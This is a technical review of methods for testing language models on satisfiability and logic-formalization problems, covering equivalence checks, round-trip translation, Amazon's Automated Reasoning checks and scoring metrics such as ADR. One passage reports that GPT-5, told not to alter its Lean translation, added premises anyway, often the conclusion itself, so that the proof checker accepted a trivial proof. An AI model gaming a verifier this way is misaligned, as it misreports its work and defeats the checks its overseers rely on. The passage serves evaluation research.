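### Testing whether two formulas are equivalent

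Comparing labels couldn't be relied on to catch the Dr. Brown error, because different formulas often share a label. Call the original clause F and the mistranslated one G:

| Project 0 | Project 1 | F = (¬p ∨ q) | G = (p ∨ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Holds | Fails |
| No | Yes | Holds | Holds |
| Yes | No | Fails | Holds |
| Yes | Yes | Holds | Holds |

The condition in the story and the original clause are both satisfiable, but they give different results for two of the four assignments. An answer that gives Dr. Brown only project 0 satisfies the condition in the story, but a checker that uses the original clause will reject it.

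The label comparison is still useful for scoring labels. If the back-translation is accurate, a puzzle that passes has the same label as its formula, even if some of its conditions are wrong. The comparison gives much less protection when a researcher also grades assignments or explanations, as Wei and colleagues do.

A stronger test uses a solver to check whether any assignment satisfies one formula but not the other. The formulas are equivalent exactly when F ∧ ¬G and G ∧ ¬F are both unsatisfiable. Here ¬G means that p and q are both false, and F holds in that case, so F ∧ ¬G is satisfiable. G ∧ ¬F is also satisfiable, with p true and q false. In each case, the solver returns an assignment on which F and G differ.

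The test needs both halves. If the story leaves out one of the conditions, every solution of F still satisfies G, so F ∧ ¬G is unsatisfiable and only G ∧ ¬F can expose the omission.

MiniSAT can't read ¬G directly if G has several clauses, because the negation isn't in CNF. The researcher can instead take each clause of G in turn, assume that all its literals are false, and run the solver on F. If every run returns "unsatisfiable", F implies G. If the same holds with F and G swapped, the two formulas are equivalent. Two formulas of 20 clauses need 40 runs, which take almost no time.

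For unsatisfiable puzzles, however, the equivalence test is no stronger than comparing labels. All unsatisfiable formulas are equivalent, since none has a solution. The musicians puzzle is therefore equivalent to "Alice performs in jazz and Alice does not perform in jazz", which is a different puzzle. A better test for SATBench would compare each clause with the back-translation of its own condition. Two clauses with no repeated variables are equivalent only if they contain the same literals, so a program can compare them without a solver. This test would also have caught the Dr. Brown error, provided the back-translation was accurate.

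*LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) describes language models that translate written requirements about text strings into logical constraints. A translation counts as formally correct only if the solver cvc5 proves it equivalent to a reference version.

### Fixed templates

A program can avoid translation errors by writing the story from a template. In Zhao and colleagues' template, each variable is a cookie flavour, "crunchy" means true, "chewy" means false, and each clause describes what one friend wants. The clause (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) becomes a statement that Alice will be happy if she gets crunchy choco, chewy vanilla or crunchy peanut. The same clause always produces the same sentence, so the researcher only has to check the template once.

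Even if the program fills in the template reliably, the English still has to express the intended logic. The clause requires at least one of the three, but "Alice will be happy if she gets one of these" strictly allows that something else could make her happy. Most readers would take "if" to mean "if and only if" here, but a model that doesn't will answer a different question. Zhao and colleagues also found that models did worse on the stories than on ordinary logical notation.

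*Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2024) pairs sentence templates with formula templates. For example, "Every carpenter admires some writer" has a fixed translation into first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some". A program fills in the nouns and verbs in both templates, and the solver z3 labels the set of formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

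The pairing still involves a decision about meaning. Under the rules that Madusanka and colleagues use, "Every artist is a musician" and "No artist is a musician" can both be true if there are no artists. A reader who assumes that artists exist would call them contradictory.

Templates also make the text repetitive and sometimes ungrammatical. Madusanka and colleagues quote a sentence from an earlier dataset: "If carrot and not steak then apples". SATBench's stories read more naturally, but each one must be checked individually.

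### Translating text into logic

Researchers also translate in the opposite direction, from a written problem or a model's free-text answer into logic that a solver can check. In SatLM, an early example presented by Ye and colleagues in 2023, a language model wrote down a problem's constraints and a solver did the reasoning. This removes mistakes in the solving step, but *Sequent-Prover* (2026) points out that a solver can return a valid result for the wrong problem if the model omits a premise or reverses an implication.

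Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for such errors in 303 logic problems written in English. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated the premises and conclusion of each problem into Lean and then wrote a proof. When the models did both steps in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic use of false translations to make a proof succeed, although their methods could have missed some cases.

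They then split the task into translation and proof, and told the models not to change the translation while writing the proof. GPT-5 still added premises in 107 of 909 runs. According to a language-model judge, the new premise in 59 of these runs was the conclusion itself. Lean accepts such a proof because the conclusion follows from itself. Comparing the premises before and after the proof step reveals the added ones.

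DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises, but it sometimes mistranslated them from the start, and comparing the two steps can't reveal such errors. In one single-pass run, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The judge missed this error, although the substitution was mentioned in the model's reasoning trace.

### Why a round trip is weaker from this side

SATBench's back-translation works as a check because SATBench starts from the correct formula. If the story is wrong and the back-translation is accurate, the final formula will differ from the original.

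When the process starts from text, there is no correct formula to compare with. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translated Texas traffic and wildlife laws into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver tested whether the two logic versions were equivalent. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the two versions were equivalent on the first attempt for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the set of laws.

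Agreement between the two formulas doesn't show that either is right. Suppose the first translation leaves out an exception in the law. An accurate English version of that formula will lack the exception too, and so will the second formula, because the later steps never use the original text.

Disagreement isn't strong evidence of a bad first translation either, since the error may have come later. One author read 25 of the translations without seeing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed the test, 13 were faithful to the law, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The remaining four translations had only minor errors. The sample is too small to give reliable rates.

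In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) measured how often a round trip misses errors. They made one change to each of many correct formulas, such as adding a negation or reversing an implication, then translated the altered formulas into English and back. The round trip accepted 78% of the wrong formulas in one benchmark and 84% in another. They used small models, but better ones wouldn't fix the problem, because a perfect translator would return every wrong formula unchanged, so all would pass.

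Their own method compares the formula with the source sentence. A hand-written grammar of English produces the possible logical readings of the sentence, and z3 tests whether the formula is equivalent to any of them. In the same tests, the method accepted every correct formula and rejected every altered one.

Clark and Katz allow several readings because a sentence can have more than one correct translation. "Every student read a book" may mean that they all read the same book, or that each student read some book. If two students read different books, only the second reading is true, so the two formulas aren't equivalent. A test against a single reference formula would reject one of these correct translations. But the grammar also allows readings that people rarely intend. The method accepted some translations of "some A is not P" as "no A is P".

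When Clark and Katz let a reasoning program answer only if every sentence had passed their check, all its answers were correct, but it answered just 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions in three benchmarks. The benchmarks use simple, regular English, and each needed its own conversion rules, so the program would probably answer a smaller share of questions about ordinary documents.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

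Amazon sells a service that checks chatbot answers in this way against a company's written policies. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works. Language models first translate the policy document into a set of logical rules, M, which people can review and correct. For each answer, language models then extract the premises, P, and the conclusion, C. In "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion is that the visitor can enter. An SMT solver then chooses between four main verdicts:

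| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impossible | M ∧ P is unsatisfiable |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ∧ C is unsatisfiable |
| Valid | M ∧ P ∧ ¬C is unsatisfiable |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P ∧ C and M ∧ P ∧ ¬C are both satisfiable |

The system tests for "impossible" first, because contradictory premises would otherwise make every conclusion valid.

In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 with tax, but the policy also lets visitors buy credits at a discount. Paying with credits reduces the senior discount but still lowers the total to about $35.34. The solver finds this case and returns "satisfiable", which means that the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the premises. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly judged the answer valid.

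To reduce translation errors, three language models translate each answer separately, and a solver compares the results. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all three translations support the same claim. This method avoids the main weakness of a round trip because each model reads the original answer, but all three may still misread it in the same way.

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 answers, three times each, using policy rules that no human had corrected. It returned "valid" for 169 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones. The same results look very different depending on the measure:

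| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Share of all 1,689 decisions that weren't false approvals | 99.4% |
| Precision | Share of "valid" verdicts that were right | 94.4% |
| Recall | Share of correct answers that received "valid" | 14.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of answers sorted correctly into valid and not valid | 42.4% |

Soundness is a generous measure here, because a system that never returned "valid" would score 100%. Precision is more relevant to someone who has received a "valid" verdict, and about one in 18 of those verdicts was wrong.

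The advantage over a language model acting as a judge was also small by that measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking approved 622 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, a precision of 92.7%. Amazon's system made far fewer false approvals mainly because it approved far fewer answers. An and colleagues defend approving fewer answers in regulated industries, where a false approval can cause harm and a person can review the answers the system doesn't approve.

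Human review of the rules seems to help. In a test with 62 statements about an airline's refund policy, several hours of corrections raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and cut false approvals from two to none. But only 18 of the statements were incorrect, and the reviewers had used some of the test cases while correcting the rules, so the true rate of false approvals could still be well above zero.

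Amazon's advertising is harder to interpret. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. The closest match to that figure in the paper is soundness, but in the same test the system detected only about one correct response in seven.

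A "valid" verdict means that the conclusion follows from the translated premises and policy. Either translation could still be unfaithful, and the premises could be false. For example, if a customer falsely claims to be a senior, the solver will accept that as a premise.

The verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the translation drops "fake" and the solver may return "valid".

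## Scoring: labels, assignments and matched pairs

A solver or checker marks each answer separately, and the researcher then combines hundreds of marks into a score. The obvious score is label accuracy, the share of formulas that a model correctly calls satisfiable or unsatisfiable. If nearly all the formulas have the same label, a model can score nearly 100% by always giving that label.

### When one label is almost always right

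A program that always printed "satisfiable" would have scored 100% on Zhang and colleagues' random formulas at 3.5 clauses per variable, but close to zero at 5.5, where almost every formula was unsatisfiable. Its average over all five ratios would mostly depend on which ratios the researchers picked.

They tested twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on the formulas, and most behaved much like that program. Their accuracy was at or near 100% at the lowest ratio and fell towards zero from 5.0 upwards. The share of formulas that MiniSAT labels satisfiable drops steeply around the threshold, but most models called a large share satisfiable at every ratio. GPT-5's share did fall, though later and more gradually than MiniSAT's. The reasoning model o1 called formulas unsatisfiable more often than the other leading models did. This raised its accuracy at high ratios but lowered it at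 3.5, where it scored below models that probably did no useful work.

Precision and recall, both used in the test of Amazon's system, have the same weakness, as does F1, which combines them as 2PR/(P + R). If every formula in a batch is unsatisfiable, every answer of "unsatisfiable" is right, so precision for that label is 1. A model that gives this answer at random one time in three then has a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. The F1 scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-reasoner both fluctuated around 0.5 at the higher ratios. Zhang and colleagues could place GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of the better scorers, in the same tier as o1 on these measures.

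### The bias towards "satisfiable"

Later studies found the same bias in other models. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) tested three models on 60 random satisfiable formulas with about 3 clauses per variable and 60 random unsatisfiable ones with about 6. Llama 4 Maverick labelled all the satisfiable formulas correctly and none of the unsatisfiable ones. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 92% of the satisfiable formulas and 27% of the unsatisfiable ones correctly. The formulas had only 12 to 30 variables, and the unsatisfiable ones had about twice as many clauses per variable, so a model could have labelled nearly all of them correctly by counting clauses, but Llama 4 didn't use that clue.

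The bias also appears in easier problems. On unsatisfiable 2-SAT formulas with 50 clauses, Es-sebbani and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B gave the correct label only 11.7% of the time. Sourav and Balwani (2026) report in *The Tell-Tale Trace* that Llama3-70B wrongly called the formula satisfiable in 80% of its completed answers on unsatisfiable formulas.

One likely cause is that an unsatisfiable formula may have assignments that satisfy every clause but one, and a model that overlooks that one clause will answer "satisfiable". To answer "unsatisfiable" by mistake, the model must either stop searching before it finds a solution or wrongly infer a contradiction.

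Sourav and Balwani told Llama3-70B to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions, and its accuracy on a set of unsatisfiable formulas rose from 13.3% to 85%. A prompt that only made the model more likely to answer "unsatisfiable" would also raise that figure, so a researcher has to run the same prompt on satisfiable formulas to tell whether the model has become better at distinguishing the two.

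A test made up entirely of unsatisfiable formulas therefore has the opposite flaw, because a program that always printed "unsatisfiable" would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test with their unsatisfiable low-ratio formulas. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables onwards. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-reasoner did better than the general-purpose models, some of which, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, failed almost completely on larger formulas. Part of o1's good result may come from its tendency to answer "unsatisfiable".

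### Matched pairs and the accurate differentiation rate

Zhang and colleagues' solution was to use matched pairs and to award a point only if the model labels both formulas correctly. They call the resulting score the accurate differentiation rate, or ADR. With M pairs,

ADR = (number of pairs with both labels correct) / M.

Let r_S be the share of satisfiable formulas that the model labels correctly, and r_U the same share for unsatisfiable formulas. Since each pair has one formula of each kind, ordinary accuracy is (r_S + r_U)/2. These two shares limit ADR without fixing it:

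max(0, r_S + r_U − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(r_S, r_U).

The upper limit holds because a pair is fully correct only if both of its labels are correct. For the lower limit, suppose a model is right on 80% of the satisfiable formulas and 70% of the unsatisfiable ones. At most 20% + 30% = 50% of the pairs can then contain an error, and the figure reaches 50% only if no pair contains two errors. So between 50% and 70% of the pairs are fully correct. If errors on the two formulas were independent, ADR would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

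The table gives the expected scores of some simple strategies and of one model with real ability:

| Strategy | r_S | r_U | Accuracy | ADR | r_S + r_U − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "satisfiable" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a fair coin for each formula | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Answer "satisfiable" at random nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Label every satisfiable formula correctly, and 60% of the others | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

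The first three strategies ignore the formula, and all have an accuracy of 0.5. ADR ranks them only by how evenly they spread their guesses. A model that answers "satisfiable" with probability p, whatever the formula, has an expected ADR of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. The baseline is therefore 0.25, and an ADR of 0.1 may come from a strongly biased model that ignores the formula just as a coin flip does.

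The last column corrects for guessing. It equals the share of pairs with both labels right minus the share with both wrong, and its expected value is zero for any strategy that ignores the formula. If a paper reports r_S and r_U alongside ADR, readers can calculate this value and see which label the model favors.

Nearly all the models had an ADR close to 1 on the smallest formulas. At 25 variables and above, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 0.5, and the models without special training for reasoning typically had an ADR below 0.2. GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables, which corresponds to 55 of 70 pairs. The 95% margin for 70 pairs is about ten percentage points either way, so GPT-5 was clearly doing more than guessing.

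### Runs that don't finish

At 50 variables, GPT-5's ADR was 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished. Zhang and colleagues left this point off their graph for that reason and mentioned it in the caption.

The ADR of 0.35 can only cover pairs in which both runs finished. If 20% of all runs finish, both runs can finish in at most 20% of the pairs, so an ADR that counted timeouts as errors couldn't exceed 0.20, and here it would be at most 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07. The sample is also small, at most 14 of the 70 pairs, of which about five would have been fully correct. The 95% interval for five out of 14 is roughly 0.16 to 0.61, which includes the 0.25 expected from coin-flipping. The fall from 0.79 to 0.35 is therefore weak evidence about how GPT-5's reasoning changes with problem size, though the timeouts show that it could no longer finish most of the problems within the time limit.

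A timeout should count as an error when measuring what a model delivers within a given time, but not when measuring how far to trust its finished answers. Excluding timeouts skews the sample towards easier formulas, as excluding unreadable replies does, so a paper should report accuracy with and without them, along with the time limit and the share of runs that finished.

The treatment of missing labels can change a model's score considerably. In Verma's results, Mistral Large 3 scored only 38% on the random satisfiable formulas, mostly because it gave no readable label for 58% of them and Verma counted each of those as an error. It got about nine in ten of the rest right, so its low score only looks like the reverse of the usual bias. Verma left another model, gpt-oss-120b, out of the main results under a rule fixed in advance, because it gave no label for 189 of 243 formulas.

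Truncated replies can also be hard to detect. Verma ran a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The company hosting the model was supposed to flag replies that reached the limit, but it flagged none of the 171 replies with a token count. Verma instead treated any reply that used at least 95% of the limit as truncated, and found 45. These included all 28 replies that gave a label for a random unsatisfiable formula, and only one of those labels was correct. A script that relied on the flag would have counted the other 27 as reasoning errors.

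Sourav and Balwani separate these cases by sorting every reply into one of four groups: complete and correct, complete and wrong, truncated or looping, and unreadable.

### The same pairs as 2-SAT, graphs and boxes

Zhang and colleagues repeated the paired test on 2-SAT, which fast algorithms can solve, with 70 pairs at each of five sizes from 5 to 50 variables. GPT-5's ADR stayed high at every size it was tested on, so its trouble with larger 3-SAT formulas doesn't come only from having to read and distinguish 50 variables. DeepSeek-reasoner's ADR dipped at 25 variables. Claude Opus 4 failed almost entirely beyond 10 variables because it called nearly every formula satisfiable.

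They also translated the 3-SAT pairs into vertex cover, which asks whether some k points of a network can touch every link, and into a three-dimensional packing problem. Both translations preserve the answer, so a model that reasons about the underlying structure should give the same answer to the formula and to its translation.

Across all models, the answers for a formula and its vertex-cover version agreed in 75.3% of cases, and when they differed, the answer for the formula was right 73% of the time. For the packing version, the answers agreed 80.2% of the time, and the answer for the formula was right in 53% of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues interpret this agreement as a sign of stable decision rules across different forms of a problem.

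A bias towards answering yes could produce the same agreement figures. A model that randomly answers yes to 85% of problems in each form will give the same answer to both forms about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). If it answers yes to 89%, agreement rises to about 80%. Since most of these models answer yes far too often, high agreement is weak evidence that they recognise two forms of one problem.

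The change in ADR is more informative. GPT-5's ADR fell from 0.79 on formulas with 25 variables to about 0.27 on the vertex-cover versions, close to the score from random guessing. The greater length of the vertex-cover versions may explain much of the drop. In the textbook translation, each variable becomes two points and each clause becomes three, so a formula with 25 variables and 94 clauses becomes a network of 332 points and 589 links.

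A smaller test used graph colouring, where neighbouring points need different colours. On graphs with 30 points, GPT-5 had a precision of 0.78, a recall of 0.76 and an accuracy of 0.77, but an ADR of 0.60. The ADR is lower than the accuracy because it requires two correct answers instead of one. If "colourable" is the positive answer, r_S was 0.76 and r_U about 0.79. Their product is 0.60, which is the ADR expected if errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues instead take the gap between the ADR and the other scores as evidence that ordinary scores overstate reasoning ability.

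### Requiring a valid assignment

ADR scores only labels, so a model can earn the point for a pair even if its assignment breaks a clause or it gives no assignment. Zhang and colleagues report that ADR correlates with how often a model's assignments are valid, but the article itself gives no figures for valid assignments.

A stricter score is easy to define. The model earns the point only if it labels the unsatisfiable formula correctly and also gives a valid assignment for the satisfiable one. Here is how the two scores treat five invented pairs:

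| Pair | Answer to the satisfiable formula | Answer to the unsatisfiable formula | ADR point | Strict point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Satisfiable", valid assignment | "Unsatisfiable" | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "Satisfiable", assignment breaks a clause | "Unsatisfiable" | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | "Satisfiable", no assignment | "Unsatisfiable" | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | "Satisfiable", valid assignment | "Satisfiable" | 0 | 0 |
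| 5 | "Unsatisfiable" | "Unsatisfiable" | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the ten labels are correct, so accuracy is 0.8. ADR is 0.6 and the strict score is 0.2.

The strict score removes most of the reward for guessing. A model that guesses labels by coin flip and gives a random assignment scores, on average, 0.25 times the chance that the assignment satisfies the formula. For a typical formula with 75 variables at these ratios, that chance is negligible.

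Es-sebbani and colleagues' 2-SAT figures show how much requiring a valid assignment can change a result. The next table covers two of their families with about ten clauses, one unsatisfiable and one satisfiable, with 60 prompts for each. The last two columns average the results for the two families, first scoring labels alone and then also requiring a valid assignment for the satisfiable one.

| Model | Unsatisfiable: correct label | Satisfiable: correct label | Satisfiable: valid assignment | Average, labels only | Average, assignment required |
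|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.7% | 100% | 1.7% | 51% | 2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 75.0% | 100% | 86.7% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.0% | 100% | 83.3% | 98% | 89% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 98.3% | 100% | 91.7% | 99% | 95% |

All four models labelled every formula in the satisfiable family correctly, but Llama 3.3 found a valid assignment for only one prompt in 60. The gap between label and assignment accuracy can widen quickly as formulas grow. At 15 clauses, Phi-4-reasoning-plus still labelled 95% of the satisfiable formulas correctly but gave a valid assignment for only 35%. Truncated replies count as errors in these figures. The two families also have different structures, so the averages can't replace a score on matched pairs.

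Even the strict score doesn't require a model to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose a model looks for an assignment, gives it if it finds one, and otherwise answers "unsatisfiable". It will label every unsatisfiable formula correctly, and if it finds assignments for 60% of the satisfiable ones, its strict score will be 0.6. Closing this gap would require a refutation or an unsatisfiable core for the unsatisfiable formula in each pair. Sourav and Balwani also count an answer of "satisfiable" only if it comes with a valid assignment, but require just the label for "unsatisfiable".

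### SATQuest's results by task and wording

Like ADR, SATQuest's decision task gives credit only if a model labels both formulas in a pair correctly. Zhao and colleagues tested nine models on 140 pairs of formulas with 3 to 16 variables and four times as many clauses as variables. The clauses vary in length, so this ratio doesn't put the formulas near the 3-SAT threshold.

Each model's overall score is an average over five tasks and four wordings:

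| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.42 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.36 |

Small models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored below 0.1. Apart from o3-mini's lead, the differences near the top are small, and each model had only one run.

The models generally did best on the decision task and somewhat worse on finding an assignment. MaxSAT came next, ahead of minimal cores and minimal correction sets.

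A follow-up on 20 of the pairs gives rough figures for this order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the wrong answers by type of error, and a human expert checked a tenth of its decisions. The table gives the share of all answers that were wrong and contained a made-up solver step or an invented logical rule. Some answers had only ordinary slips and are not counted, so the true error rates may be higher.

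| Task | o3-mini | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an assignment | 10% | 60% | 65% |
| MaxSAT | 45% | 25% | 75% |
| Minimal correction set | 75% | 100% | 95% |
| Minimal core | 50% | 100% | 80% |

QwQ-32B failed every core and correction-set problem in this sample. Its low MaxSAT figure does not fit the general order, but each entry is based on only 20 answers.

Wording also affected the results, though it made little difference to o3-mini. All the models did best with ordinary logical notation, followed by DIMACS, and worst with the two story formats. One is the cookie story, and the other describes each clause by what would make a friend unhappy. In that version, (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) means that Alice is unhappy only if she gets chewy choco, crunchy vanilla and chewy peanut together, so the model has to turn an "and" back into an "or".

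When problems were written in DIMACS instead of logical notation, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at finding assignments fell by 9% and QwQ-32B's by 10%, which is surprising because the two formats contain the same information. In one reply, DeepSeek-R1 took a clause with the literals −5 and −1 to mean that both variables must be false, when only one has to be. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were less sensitive to the format, and they sometimes rewrote the DIMACS file in logical notation before starting. A score from a single format therefore partly measures how familiar the model is with that format.

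### Which models these numbers describe

None of these scores shows what current models can do, because the tests used older models. Zhao and colleagues presented SATQuest at a conference in July 2026, but the newest model they tested, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. Zhang and colleagues also published in July 2026, and their newest model was GPT-5, from August 2025. Among the tests that required valid assignments, the one by Utsho and colleagues included slightly newer models, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

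Apparently no published test has asked models from the second half of 2026 to label formulas or find assignments without running code. The closest is a programming benchmark. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, asked twelve models to write a Python program for each of 2,114 problem descriptions. The descriptions cover twelve pairs of related problems, such as 3-SAT and 2-SAT, in which one is NP-complete and the other has a fast algorithm. A program passes only if it solves every test case. For problems such as satisfiability, a checker tests the program's answer against the constraints, so any valid assignment counts.

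| Model | 3-SAT | 2-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 30.1% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 61.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | 87.7% |

These figures are low partly by design. A language model repeatedly rewrote each description, hiding the problem's name and adding misleading context, until a panel of four other models failed to solve it or ten rounds had passed. The scores therefore measure whether a model can recognise a disguised problem and write working code for it, and they can't be compared with ADR.

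On 3-SAT, Gemma-3-27B, a small model from early 2025, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol averaged 68.4% on all the NP-complete problems and Gemma only 25.0%. Perhaps a brute-force program was enough for many of the satisfiability tests, while stronger models wrote more elaborate solvers that were more likely to contain bugs.

When Sayeedi and colleagues gave programs ten times as long to run, accuracy on NP-complete problems rose only from 28.5% to 31.9%, so slow programs don't explain most of the failures. Crashes made up 44.1% of the failures on these problems, and nearly half of the crashes came from malformed or truncated code. About a fifth of the failures therefore resembled unreadable replies more than wrong algorithms.

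## What a correct answer shows about the reasoning

Researchers often test models on satisfiability problems to learn whether the models can reason. A solver can confirm that the final answer is right, but the argument in the reasoning trace may still contain mistakes. Even if the argument is correct, the model may have reached its answer another way.

### Right and wrong answers, sound and unsound reasoning

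Take the unsatisfiable formula with five clauses from earlier sections:

(x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁) ∧ (¬x₂)

A model's reply could combine a right or wrong answer with sound or unsound reasoning:

| Answer | Reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | "x₁ and x₂ must be false and x₄ true. The third clause then makes x₃ false, so the first clause has no true literal. Unsatisfiable." |
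| Right | Unsound | "The second clause requires x₄, but the first contains ¬x₄. Unsatisfiable." |
| Wrong | Sound | The same derivation as in the first example, but with "Satisfiable" on the last line by mistake |
| Wrong | Unsound | "x₁ and x₂ must be false and x₄ true, so x₃ must be true for the first clause. Satisfiable." |

The argument from x₄ and ¬x₄ fails because x₁ or x₃ could still make the first clause true. But MiniSAT also returns "unsatisfiable", so a researcher who compares only the labels would mark this reply correct. The researcher also couldn't distinguish a slip on the last line from a bad argument when both produce the wrong label. A checker is a little more helpful when the model gives an assignment, because it can identify the clause the assignment violates, here (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).

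A valid assignment for a satisfiable formula is correct however the model found it, so someone who needs a timetable can use the assignment without reading the model's reasoning trace. For a large formula, a valid assignment is also good evidence that the model has some effective method. With 75 variables and 3.5 clauses per variable, a random assignment has less than one chance in 10¹⁵ of satisfying every clause.

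A correct answer could still come from a shortcut. Es-sebbani and colleagues tested models on satisfiable 2-SAT formulas in which one group of clauses had only unnegated variables and another had only negated ones. Models did better when one group was much larger than the other. The researchers suggest that models were giving most variables the value that suited the larger group, which often works without much reasoning about how the clauses interact.

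### SATBench's scores for labels and traces

Wei and colleagues scored both labels and traces on SATBench, their set of puzzles written from formulas. They tested 22 models without tools. Average label accuracy fell from 76.3% on easy puzzles (4 to 19 clauses) to 59.0% on medium ones (20 to 30) and 53.3% on hard ones (31 to 50).

The next table gives label accuracy for five of the models. The last column applies the correction for guessing, r_S + r_U − 1, to the hard puzzles.

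| Model | All puzzles | Hard, satisfiable | Hard, unsatisfiable | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 89.4% | 91.1% | 65.0% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.5% | 71.4% | 83.6% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.0% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.7% | 82.5% | 42.1% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 81.1% | 18.9% | 0.00 |

The 65.0% that o4-mini scored on hard unsatisfiable puzzles is further above chance than Wei and colleagues suggest when they describe it as close to the 50% that random guessing would achieve. The model missed only 9% of the hard satisfiable puzzles, and a guesser that answered "unsatisfiable" that rarely would get only about 9% of the unsatisfiable ones right. GPT-4o does look like a guesser, because it answered "satisfiable" about 81% of the time whether or not the puzzle had a solution.

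For the five models with the best label accuracy, Wei and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the trace whenever the label was right:

| Model | Satisfiable: label right | Satisfiable: trace also accepted | Unsatisfiable: label right | Unsatisfiable: trace also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95.0% | 73.2% | 83.6% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1% | 63.3% | 85.0% | 71.1% |
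| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0% | 46.1% | 66.4% | 61.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 51.9% | 60.7% | 52.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on satisfiable puzzles dropped by 37 percentage points when the trace also had to be correct, but by only 5 points on unsatisfiable ones. The other models show the same pattern less strongly. Wei and colleagues conclude that models often answer "satisfiable" without having found a valid assignment. This fits the bias towards "satisfiable" found in other studies.

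### How reliable the judge was

A human check of 100 examples found that GPT-4o had judged 93% of the traces correctly. Its main error was to miss part of an assignment and reject a sound answer, so the trace scores for satisfiable puzzles are probably a little low. A 7% error rate is too small to explain Claude's 37-point drop, unless GPT-4o was much worse at judging Claude's replies than other models', which a sample of 100 can't rule out.

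On satisfiable puzzles, GPT-4o had to extract the values from the trace and then evaluate every clause. The extraction may need a language model, because the traces describe people and events instead of numbered variables, but a short program can evaluate the clauses exactly. Wei and colleagues could have passed the extracted values to such a program. They could also have avoided the extraction by asking for the values in a fixed format.

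GPT-4o was also prompted to treat any variable missing from the trace as false, so the verdict on an incomplete answer may depend on this default.

For unsatisfiable puzzles, GPT-4o compared the trace with one unsatisfiable core that a solver had found. A formula can have several cores, so a model could lose credit for deriving a real contradiction from a different set of clauses. GPT-4o also had to judge only whether the trace reflected the cause of the contradiction, so it could accept an argument with a faulty step. The first error would lower the score and the second would raise it, and it is hard to know which effect is larger.

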